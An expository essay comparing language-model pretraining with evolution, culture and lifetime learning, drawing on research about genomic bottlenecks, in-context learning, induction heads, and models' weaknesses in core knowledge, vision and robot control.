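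A mammal's genome has no room for a wiring diagram of the brain, so it must contain rules for growing one. Such rules can be very compact. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Zador calls the limit on how much information the genome can pass between generations the "genomic bottleneck", and suggests that it may be an advantage, because rules short enough to fit are likely to be general. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, for example, which suggests that evolution reuses the same basic circuit. He also notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so there seems to be no physical reason why ours couldn't be larger.

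Developers avoid this bottleneck when they reuse a pretrained network. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes, about as much data as 250 human genomes. Developers copy all the weights to start the next stage of training, so the model can keep many specific facts, whereas an animal's genome has to leave out almost all such details.

Zador argues that a neural network's training has to make up for both evolution and childhood, in answer to the common complaint that networks need far more examples than a child does. Amodei later gave the same answer. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for supervised learning. Karpathy's remark about "crappy evolution", made six years later, rests on a similar idea. Unlike Karpathy, Zador took the idea as a reason for engineers to look for better wiring rules, and he thought that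 only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities.

### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a small set of rules could produce a network that works without training. They used a large network that represents the brain and performs a task, and a smaller one that represents the genome. The smaller network receives the labels of two neurons in the larger one and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair of neurons generates all of the larger network's connections.

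The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network could only do this approximately. They used its approximation as the large network's new starting point and repeated the process, in one case 500 times. They wanted the small network, the "genome", to produce a large network that performed well at "birth", before any training of its own.

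On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the genome had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. The newborn network got 94% of digits right, compared with 10% for a random network and about 98% for a fully trained one. On small colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes, a network with 92-fold compression got 76% right at birth and 89% after full training. The method also worked on networks trained by reinforcement learning. In the video game BeamRider, a newborn network played almost as well as a trained one at about 3,500-fold compression, which is well short of the 16,000-fold or more that a human brain requires.

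Whether the inherited structure helped with a new task depended on how general it was. A genome from the digit task slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. A genome from the photographs cut the time needed to learn to recognise house numbers from about twenty passes through the data to one, which was as good as copying all the original weights. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which tends to detect simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers, which are more specific to the original task, made learning slower than starting from random weights.

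Compression also seemed to discourage odd solutions. Networks controlling a simulated cheetah often learned to move it forward by tumbling or sliding on its back, but those that started from a compressed genome made it run normally. They also adapted faster than uncompressed networks when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. The compression in this experiment was only about fivefold.

These results support Zador's claim that a bottleneck can keep what is general and discard some of the rest. They are less informative about how evolution found its rules, because the researchers used gradients where evolution uses selection, and after each round they wrote what the large network had learned back into the genome, which animals can't do. The paper acknowledges both differences. The finding most relevant to AI may be that, on the photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher level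 than random ones but then improved along the same curve, so they had inherited no greater ability to learn.

### What adults bring to a video game

People also begin new tasks with a head start. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured it with a simple game in which the player must climb ladders, avoid enemies, collect a key and reach a door. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them the goal. They then changed how the game looked while keeping its structure the same, and gave each version to 120 new players.

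| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Pictures are misleading, e.g. enemies look like coins | 6.1 minutes |
| As with the textured empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
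| Plain blocks with decoy blocks all around them | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these visual cues about objects are hidden | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players explored almost at random and died about 40 times on average, compared with three times in the original. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay.

To test whether the changes simply made the game harder to see, the researchers ran a reinforcement learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Its performance hardly changed, except when they removed visual similarity, which its type of network assumes by design. Even before the changes, the agent was much slower than people, taking about four million actions to finish a simple game that people finished in about 3,000. But priors can also mislead. In another game, players went straight to a princess and missed rewards hidden in empty space, while an agent moving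 at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The study can't show which of these priors evolved, because the players were adults who had learned what keys and ladders are for and had probably played other games. Dubey and colleagues point out that the most important priors, such as treating distinct objects as worth exploring, also appear earliest in infancy. Those priors could be innate, or people could learn them first and so have the most practice with them. Separating the two explanations would require something like the chick experiments.

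The ambiguity is encouraging for an engineer because learned knowledge can serve as a prior just as an inherited expectation would. People learn from experience and culture that a key opens a door, and they can use that knowledge when they play a new game.

### Is the human advantage a better way of learning?

Sutskever told Patel that evolution may have supplied "a small amount of the most useful information possible". But people are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He takes this as evidence of a better method of learning, and said that people "might have just better machine learning, period."

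The size of the genome supports his view, since 0.8 gigabytes leaves little room for detailed knowledge, but a good learning rule could be short. It is also hard to see how the core knowledge of a chick or a baby would help someone debug a program.

Sutskever's premise is less secure for mathematics. Infants have some sense of number, and *Origins of Knowledge* reports that individual differences in it predict children's later mathematical ability. Spelke argues that core knowledge of number and geometry helps people learn new concepts in both. These systems can explain at most how people get started, since comparing eight dots with sixteen is far from proving a theorem. Sutskever also included language among the skills that evolution probably did not provide for. Zador disagrees, and thinks that inborn circuits may provide a scaffold for language, with each child learning the particular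 words and grammar.

A more serious difficulty is that a student who picks up programming in a few months has already spent many years learning to use language, follow instructions and plan. The video-game study shows how much such background can matter. People also designed programming languages and mathematical notation for other people to use, and teachers have had generations to find explanations that work. Some of what looks like a superior learning method may instead be a good match between human culture and human minds.

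These objections weaken the inference but don't refute it. A large language model has also trained on far more textbooks than any student has read, so a lack of background knowledge can't easily explain why it would need more examples. Sutskever also suggests that people may have an unusually robust sense of how well they are doing, which he links to evolved emotions, and that a single neuron may do more computing than researchers assume. No experiment described here tests these explanations against each other. But the chick studies suggest that his distinction between a complicated prior and a better way of learning is too sharp, because an inborn preference for animal-like motion is very simple knowledge that mainly improves what the chick learns next.

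### Culture as a second inheritance

People also inherit a great deal through culture. In his interview with Sutton, Patel described the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that many of the skills on which human societies depend are too complicated for any individual to work out. Hunting seals in the Arctic, for example, takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely. A novice has to copy experienced hunters first and can perhaps make small improvements later. Such skills develop as people build on one another's improvements over many generations.

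In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich uses bitter manioc to show why trial and error can fail. The root, a staple crop in parts of the Amazon, contains chemicals that release cyanide. Traditional processing involves scraping, grating, washing and waiting for days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but can leave enough poison to cause harm over several years. A cook who left out steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong. In reinforcement learning terms, the reward comes too late and is too hard to connect with the action. Someone who copies the whole procedure without understanding it does better than someone who tries to improve it by experience.

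Children do copy in this way. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees and children*, showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstration began with a useless step, putting the stick into a hole at the top. When the box was opaque, both groups copied everything. When it was transparent and they could see that the first step achieved nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip it, but most of the children still copied it. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation*, found that children kept copying useless steps even after the experimenters told them to leave out anything unnecessary. Such copying would be sensible when preparing manioc, even though it looks foolish with a transparent box.

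Sutton accepts Henrich's account of the seal hunters, but he told Patel that psychology recognises "no basic animal learning process called imitation", and that people were animals before they had language. The chimpanzees' behaviour in the box experiment fits his view that human-style copying is not basic to animal learning. When Patel said researchers should try to explain what lets people go to the moon, Sutton disagreed and said they have to understand the ways people are animals.

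They are trying to explain different things. Imitation is a detail in explaining how any animal gets by, but it matters a great deal for building a system that can do engineering or medicine, because a person learning alone by trial and error would not develop either in a lifetime. Still, Sutton has a point that other abilities come before imitation. A child who copies a hunter can already see, move and keep track of hidden objects, and copying would be of little use without them.

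In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik (2023) argue that language models are best understood as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people have already found out. Children also learn from others, but they explore the world and revise their beliefs about cause and effect. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) develop the comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. Gopnik agrees with Sutton that imitating text is different from finding out what is true, but she considers passing on knowledge valuable in itself. Her description fits a base model better than one trained extensively with reinforcement learning, since rewards can favour solutions that no person wrote down.

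Text is mainly a record of what people inherit through culture rather than through genes, and its capacity to store information is similar to culture's. Ten trillion tokens take up roughly 40 terabytes, as much as 50,000 human genomes. Pretraining on text teaches a model manioc recipes, mathematical notation and how to use keys, none of which people inherit genetically.

Genetic inheritance enters text only indirectly. Writers rarely explain that a hidden object still exists, because every reader knows it. But they describe people looking for lost keys, and a model can predict such stories better if it represents where the keys are. It may therefore reconstruct some core knowledge from the behaviour of people who were born with it or acquired it in infancy. Other parts of the inheritance, such as a colt's control of its legs, show up much less in writing. Karpathy's comparison of pretraining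 to evolution reasonably describes pretraining's role, which is to give reinforcement learning a competent starting point, but "crappy culture" would better describe what the model receives.

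## Does pretraining supply knowledge or a way of learning?

A genome is too small to hold a brain's wiring, so evolution must pass on mostly a recipe for growing a brain that learns. Pretraining sets a network's weights directly, and the weights end up containing many facts. In his conversation with Karpathy, Patel raised this difference as a point in Sutton's favour. He said evolution "gives us the algorithm to find the knowledge", whereas a model's weights are already the finished brain. He also suggested that the comparison might still hold if pretraining teaches a model how to learn, since it would then resemble the search for an algorithm, but not if it only supplies knowledge.

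Karpathy answered that pretraining does two unrelated things. It stores knowledge, and it forms circuits in the network that can carry out procedures, including learning from the text the model is given. He thinks the circuits are the valuable part and that the stored knowledge may be holding models back.

The objection also slightly oversimplifies biology, since the chicks' inborn preference for animal-like motion is a simple kind of knowledge. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, credit evolution with innate structures that enable both rapid learning and ready-made reflexes. The objection is therefore strongest if the ability to learn that pretraining produces is weak or illusory.

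### Learning without changing the weights

Given "1 gives 3, 2 gives 6, 4 gives", a good language model continues with 12. Given "1 gives 5, 2 gives 10, 4 gives", it continues with 20. Because the weights are the same in both cases, they must hold a procedure for working out the answer from the number pairs.

The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer updates these lists using information from earlier tokens. By the last layer, the list for the final "gives" reflects the pattern in the pairs, and the network converts it into a high probability for 12. When the conversation ends, the program discards these intermediate results, and the model is unchanged. Patel compared this temporary learning, called in-context learning, to what people learn in a lifetime, and pretraining to the evolution that made such learning possible.

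The example is questionable, though, because any model has seen the three-times table often in pretraining, and the pairs may only indicate which familiar table to use. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes researchers who hold that in-context learning always works this way, with examples only locating a task the model has already learned. It also describes experiments that are harder to explain this way. When researchers flipped the labels in the examples, as if someone had marked every favourable film review "negative", small models often ignored the flip and went by the usual meaning of the words. But sufficiently large models could learn to sort inputs into classes whose labels were unrelated to the inputs' content.

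The locating theory has a precise form, which shows where it must fail. It treats the model as weighing up possible tasks:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(examples | task) × P(task)

P(task) is how common the task was in pretraining. If it is zero, the product stays at zero however many examples the user supplies, so a model that only locates tasks could never learn a new one. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) treats a task that never appeared whole in pretraining as a composition of others. On this view, in-context learning can go beyond what pretraining covered, but only by recombining it. That limit would probably be loose, since much of what people learn also recombines things they know.

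*CL-bench* (2026) tests how well models learn from material they have never seen. Its 1,899 tasks depend on knowledge that models could not have picked up in pretraining, which is supplied in 500 documents or other contexts. In February 2026, the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so this result doesn't show what is possible now. But it does show that a model could be very knowledgeable and clearly capable of in-context learning, and still fail most of the time when a task required new knowledge.

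### Induction heads

Transformers use attention heads to move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that one kind of head accounts for most in-context learning.

Suppose a story introduces a character called Tamsin Okoro, and the word "Tamsin" appears again a page later. A head in an early layer has already added to each token a record of the token before it, so "Okoro" is marked as following "Tamsin". At the second "Tamsin", an induction head in a later layer gives a high weight to any token whose record matches the current token. It therefore attends to "Okoro" and raises the probability that "Okoro" comes next. The rule is that if B followed A earlier, B will probably follow A again.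 This rule works for random tokens too, so the network cannot be relying on memorized phrases.

Literal copying doesn't solve the number problem, because 12 hasn't appeared yet. Olsson and colleagues suggested that similar circuits in larger models match things that are alike but not identical, and found heads that seemed to do so. They studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads formed during a short period early in training, just as the models became much better at using context. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Their evidence for large models was only correlational, and they described it as preliminary.

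In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) revised the account. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt instead gave twelve models ten worked examples of a task and then a new input, which is closer to what people usually mean by learning from examples. They compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output is a compact representation of the task. Adding that representation to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without examples.

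Induction heads tend to score fairly high on the measure used to identify function vector heads, and vice versa, so Yin and Steinhardt disabled each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling the induction heads then did about as little harm as disabling random heads, whereas disabling the function vector heads badly reduced accuracy. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, but none changed from function vector heads into induction heads. The researchers speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism of function vector heads.

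Induction heads still matter for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to guessing on artificial token sequences, and severely impaired a model with 3 billion. Those sequences are more like repeated text than like ten worked examples, which may explain why the results differ.

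### Gradient descent inside the network

For the number pairs, researchers have a more exact theory. The pairs lie on a line through zero, y = wx, and the problem is to find w. An ordinary program could start from w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error. With N pairs and a step size η, this gives

w = (η/N) × Σ xᵢyᵢ

and so, for a new input x,

prediction = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

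With the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and a step size of 0.4, w comes to 0.2 × (3 + 12) = 3, and the prediction for 4 is 12. (This step size happens to suit these two pairs. Others would need more steps.)

The second formula also describes attention. An attention layer multiplies the new input by each earlier input, uses the results as weights on the earlier outputs, and adds up the weighted outputs. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a single layer of simplified attention can perform exactly one step of gradient descent in this way, without changing its own weights. They then trained such a layer from a random start on a stream of regression problems, each with a new rule to discover. Its weights ended up almost identical to the ones they had worked out by hand. Ordinary training had produced a network that runs a small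 learning algorithm nobody had programmed into it.

Von Oswald and colleagues warned that gradient descent would explain only part of what happens in real models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a model pretrained on natural text. They found that putting examples in the context changed the model's outputs differently from running gradient descent on the same examples. Even for regression, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a faster method, which also uses how the gradient changes. When Patel said that in-context learning is not gradient descent, Karpathy replied that it might be doing something similar internally, but nobody knows.

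The comparison with evolution doesn't depend much on which algorithm the network uses. Patel's condition was that pretraining should produce a learner, and the regression experiments show that training a network only to predict can do that. They don't show that a model trained on text has acquired a learning method as general as a child's.

### Why text produces learners

The next-token loss doesn't explicitly reward learning from context, so something about the data must favour it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause using handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed a transformer eight characters with their labels and then a ninth to label. In the basic version, each character always had the same label, so the network could succeed by memorising the labels.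 The researchers then tested it on characters it had never seen, with randomly assigned labels, so it could succeed only by using the examples in the sequence.

Networks learned from context if the training data contained many different, rare characters and was "bursty", meaning that a character that appeared once in a sequence tended to appear again. It also helped if a character's drawings varied, or if its label changed between sequences. All these conditions make memorising less effective compared with checking the context. Language meets them too. Most names are rare overall, but a name that occurs once in a document will probably occur again, and many words change their meaning with the subject. Older recurrent networks did not learn from context when trained on the same data, so the architecture mattered as well.

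Later work mostly confirms this account and adds detail. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) treats burstiness, rare tokens and variation as established causes of in-context learning, which emerges much later or never without them. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that repetition within a context made in-context learning emerge about four times as fast, at some risk of overfitting. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) adds that natural text often repeats whole phrases exactly, and argues that this repetition helps in-context learning persist once it has formed.

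In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested the idea on ordinary English web text. Whether induction heads formed depended most on how often pairs of adjacent tokens recurred within a context and how reliably the same second token followed the first. Models that saw only 16 tokens at a time never formed them. A formula based on batch size (the number of text passages per weight update) and passage length predicted when the heads would appear, and model size made no significant difference.

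The heads also appear very early in training. Previous studies put their formation between 64 million and 3 billion tokens in, and even the upper figure is only 0.02% of a 15-trillion-token run. The simplest machinery for learning from context therefore takes little training, and the rest of pretraining must go into more abstract circuits and a great deal of knowledge.

In-context learning doesn't seem to require human-written data. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) reports it in models trained on DNA sequences. If pretraining were valuable only because it produces a learner, other data with the right kind of repetition might work as well as text.

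### How much does a model store per token?

Patel wondered why models seem so much more intelligent when they learn from context than when they learn from pretraining, and suggested that the amount they store might be relevant. His example was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight:

(70 × 10⁹ × 16 bits) ÷ (15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 0.07 bits per token

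While it reads, the model also keeps intermediate results for every token in its context, so that later tokens can refer to them. For this model, they come to 2,048 numbers in each of 80 layers, at two bytes per number:

80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes per token

That is about 35 million times as much. Karpathy agreed that the difference is important. He compares what a model retains from pretraining to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago, and the context to working memory. Models therefore answer questions about a book much better when the user pastes in the relevant chapter.

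But the ratio greatly exaggerates how much more a model learns from its context. A computer can regenerate all 320 kilobytes from the text and the weights, so they add no information to what those already contain. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one takes at most 17 bits. Nearly all of the 2.6 million bits that the model stores for a token are intermediate results, saved to avoid recalculating them.

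The figure of 0.07 bits is an average and is probably misleading. Karpathy says models can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice in training, so they store much more than the average from some tokens, though they may store hardly anything from the thousandth copy of a stock phrase.

More fundamentally, the space that stored material takes up is a poor guide to how much it helps. The rule "multiply by three" fits in a few bytes and works for every number, while a table of a million products takes megabytes and doesn't cover the next number. A better measure would be how much the material improves performance on problems the learner hasn't seen.

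### Three ways to line up the processes

Whether pretraining resembles evolution also depends on what we compare with a lifetime.

| Pretraining resembles | What plays the part of evolution | What plays the part of lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Pretraining | In-context learning, and reinforcement learning after pretraining |
| A lifetime | Engineers who design the network and write the training code | Pretraining and all later training |
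| Something between the two | Engineers' design choices and part of pretraining | The rest of pretraining, later training and in-context learning |

Karpathy uses the mapping in the first row, and Amodei prefers the one in the last row. Two AI safety researchers, Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes, are the main proponents of treating pretraining as a lifetime.

Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues against expecting AI abilities to jump suddenly because human abilities did. He points out that if a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Death then erases everything the individual learned, apart from what culture preserves. Evolution can favour animals that learn well, but it can't edit what they have learned. In AI training, by contrast, gradient descent directly changes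 the weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills. No sensible developer would run a billion steps of learning, delete the result and make one small adjustment to the starting point.

Pope thinks human abilities grew rapidly once culture reduced this waste by passing on some of what each generation learned. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Pretraining starts from what culture has accumulated, which is another reason to see it as closer to a cultural education than to evolution.

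Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, reaches a similar mapping from neuroscience. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write to train and run a system, lifetime learning to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model in use. In his mapping, engineers replace evolution. He argues that they are well suited to the job because good learning algorithms rest on a few general principles, and because running them takes so much computation that an automated search for them is impractical.

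This mapping fits best if most of the brain begins with no useful content. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, starts out producing useless signals. He says genes supply this part's learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns. He attributes newborns' abilities to older structures such as the brainstem. In mice, for example, the brainstem has a circuit for detecting birds overhead that connects directly to one for running away.

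Byrnes admits that evidence from infants is hard to interpret, because infants have already had time to learn, perhaps even in the womb. Training by retinal waves would be compatible with his proposal, because it happens within the individual's lifetime. Evidence that the cortex guides useful behaviour before any learning would count against the proposal.

Pope and Byrnes are right about what happens to the weights, but for in-context learning, pretraining is an outer loop, as evolution is. A network predicts the later tokens of a document better if it has made good use of the earlier ones, so training favours weights that let it adapt quickly. The network starts the next document without what it picked up in context from the last one, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies, though these "lifetimes" are very short. Von Oswald and colleagues describe transformer training similarly,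 as slow learning that prepares a network for fast learning.

The same isn't true of reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. Any help pretraining gives there is a by-product, and may be mostly useful knowledge. Pope mentions a well-known method that trains a network's starting weights specifically so that it can learn new tasks in a few steps. In follow-up work, removing almost all of the fast learning left performance about the same, which suggests that the starting weights helped mainly by representing the inputs well.

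Byrnes considered in-context learning in his essay and discounted it. He granted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, "sorta" learns in its earlier layers and applies the result in later ones, but he doubted that this was the right kind of learning for general intelligence. A person working on a hard problem keeps revising what they know, and each new idea builds on the last. Someone whose knowledge was frozen, he wrote, would be like an amnesiac. Current models partly escape this criticism because they write out long chains of reasoning and read them back, so they can use a conclusion from one step in the next, but the criticism still applies to anything they need to retain beyond the context.

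### The cognitive core

If pretraining supplies both knowledge and a way of learning, researchers might be able to keep only the second. Karpathy told Patel that he would like them to remove much of what models remember and leave a "cognitive core", which would contain the methods of thinking and problem-solving and look up facts when it needed them. He guessed that in twenty years a core with a billion weights could be very good to talk to. Patel thought it might be far smaller, since the model size needed for the same ability had been falling so quickly. Karpathy thinks today's models are so large because most internet text is rubbish and they use most of their capacity to memorise it.

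He wants models to have less memory because they rely on it when they shouldn't. For nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot, he wrote his own code for coordinating several processors. The coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard tool, which he had left out on purpose. He thinks people, by contrast, have to look for general patterns because they are bad at memorising. Patel pointed out that young children learn languages easily while forgetting almost everything from their first years.

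The experiments on in-context learning provide indirect and mixed evidence. As Karpathy would expect, Chan and colleagues found that the conditions which made networks better at memorising labels generally made them worse at learning from context, and that some networks lost the ability to learn from context as training went on. But when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions found in natural languages, a single network did both well, so knowledge doesn't have to crowd out learning, at least at that scale. The experiments with flipped labels also fit his view poorly, because the small models, which have the least room for facts, relied most on what they had learned in pretraining.

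Small models have weaker circuits as well as fewer facts, so a fair test would hold size and compute constant. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text that teaches it to look up facts, then compare how well they learn unfamiliar material, such as the contexts in *CL-bench*. If Karpathy's proposal is right, the model with fewer facts should do better.

A core with little stored knowledge could also do worse, because understanding a new document takes a lot of prior knowledge. A model can't learn an unfamiliar tax rule from its context unless it already knows what income is. Karpathy accepts that a core would need some basic curriculum, since a model that had to look everything up couldn't think in its head.

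## Which abilities that evolution supplies do text-trained models lack?

A model can learn what income is by reading, because people often write about it. They have less reason to describe how a cup looks when a spoon hides part of it, or how to shift their weight before lifting a leg. If pretraining on text substitutes for evolution, models should do worst at perceptual and motor abilities like these, which people acquire early and rarely put into words.

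Researchers can't easily isolate the abilities that text-trained models lack, because tests of early abilities mostly use pictures, videos or movement, and today's leading models have trained on images as well as text. Developers often build an image-reading model by training a pretrained language model to use the output of a separate image-processing network. If such a model loses track of a hidden ball, it may lack the idea that hidden objects persist, or it may have misread the picture.

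### Early and late abilities

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, put together 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, most of them multiple-choice, to compare early and late abilities. The questions cover 12 abilities, grouped by the stage at which the psychologist Jean Piaget thought children acquire them. Some videos test object permanence by showing a ball disappearing under one of several cups, which then change places. The model has to say where the ball is. They tested 230 models and rotated the order of the answers so that a habit of picking the first one wouldn't help.

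These are some of the results for people and for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1:

| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing where one object ends and another begins | Early | 86% | 87% | 79% |
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | Early | 88% | 53% | 57% |
| Intuitive physics | Middle | 92% | 59% | 75% |
| Seeing a scene from someone else's position | Middle | 92% | 43% | 55% |
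| Understanding intentions | Late | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Using tools | Late | 92% | 97% | 98% |

Larger models did better on the late abilities, but size helped significantly less on seven of the nine early and middle ones. Larger models did worse on perspective-taking. Models trained to reason step by step did not perform significantly differently from their ordinary counterparts on ten of the twelve abilities.

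The pattern imperfectly fits the idea that people don't write down what everyone knows. Models were about as good as people at telling objects apart, which is one of the earliest abilities to develop. The biggest gap was in perspective-taking, but Li and colleagues place that ability in middle childhood, so this gap is weak evidence about what evolution supplies. Object permanence is the clearest deficit in an early ability, although following a ball through a shuffle also takes good tracking.

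The models may have had some of the knowledge they seemed to lack but failed to use it. Adding a short description of the concept to the question raised average accuracy by more than 6%, while most other prompts didn't help.

Li and colleagues also paired 45 questions with altered versions that had the same wording but the opposite correct answer. In one original, a bridge seems to narrow in the distance, and a model has to recognise that this is only an effect of perspective. Most models beat chance on both versions, but unlike people, almost all did better on one version than on the other. Some of the largest, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions. They had apparently learned what is usually true of such pictures and answered accordingly even when the picture was an exception.

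### Easy questions, sixteen times over

The newest of those models date from early 2025, and current ones rarely fail so badly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had to search for easy questions that recent models still got wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

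The 544 questions come in 136 families, each with four questions that share the same logic but differ in their details. The Google researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a small panel had failed it at least once. They also gave the original question in each family to four people and dropped the family if fewer than three solved it.

Eighteen models then answered every question six times. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

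A model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on each try would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

People working without a calculator answered 91% of the original questions correctly on average, fewer than the best models did. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask people the same question repeatedly, so their results can't show that models are less consistent than people. People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation, while models did the reverse. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Misreading the picture was also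 the most common kind of error in *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images.

Extra reasoning helped little with vision. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 percentage points on mathematics and symbols but only 3 points on vision. Reasoning in words can help a model catch arithmetic mistakes but not recover details it missed in the image.

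Very little of the exam tests inborn knowledge. Only four of its 136 families are in the category that includes gravity and object permanence, and people have to learn other skills it tests, such as reading a neon sign. The exam mainly shows that models still see less reliably than they reason. Sutskever thought evolution may explain a lot about human vision, and evolution does seem to have supplied something for vision that text doesn't.

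Models look much better when a task needs knowledge of objects but little fine vision. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, abstract games that come without instructions and are designed to assume only core knowledge. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in its own logical shorthand. By contrast, the agent that learned from scratch in the 2018 video-game study was far slower than people. GPT-6 Astra also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so its performance can't be credited to text alone, but it clearly starts a new game with useful expectations.

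### Controlling a body

A language model outputs tokens, so controlling a robot requires some way to turn tokens into movement. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared several ways. In the most direct, the model writes out numbers for the forces on the robot's joints, observes the result, and writes the next set. It can also write a program that reads the sensors and sets the forces by itself. Or it can give simple commands, such as a speed and a direction, to a separate network that can already make the robot walk.

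Text-trained models mostly failed to control robots directly, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the model produced its next output. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce one only every few seconds. No model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up, either by direct control or by writing a program. With a robot arm, which doesn't have to balance, the best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Models did much better when a pretrained network handled the movement. They could then steer a four-legged robot through simple environments.

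Four months later, newer models did better in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The benchmarking firm gave them control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running code to move the robot. They practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only their notes and code. They then tried each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

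GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting parts onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. A program can calculate where a piano key is and move a finger there, but cloth changes shape as soon as the robot touches it, which probably makes it much harder to handle with code written in advance.

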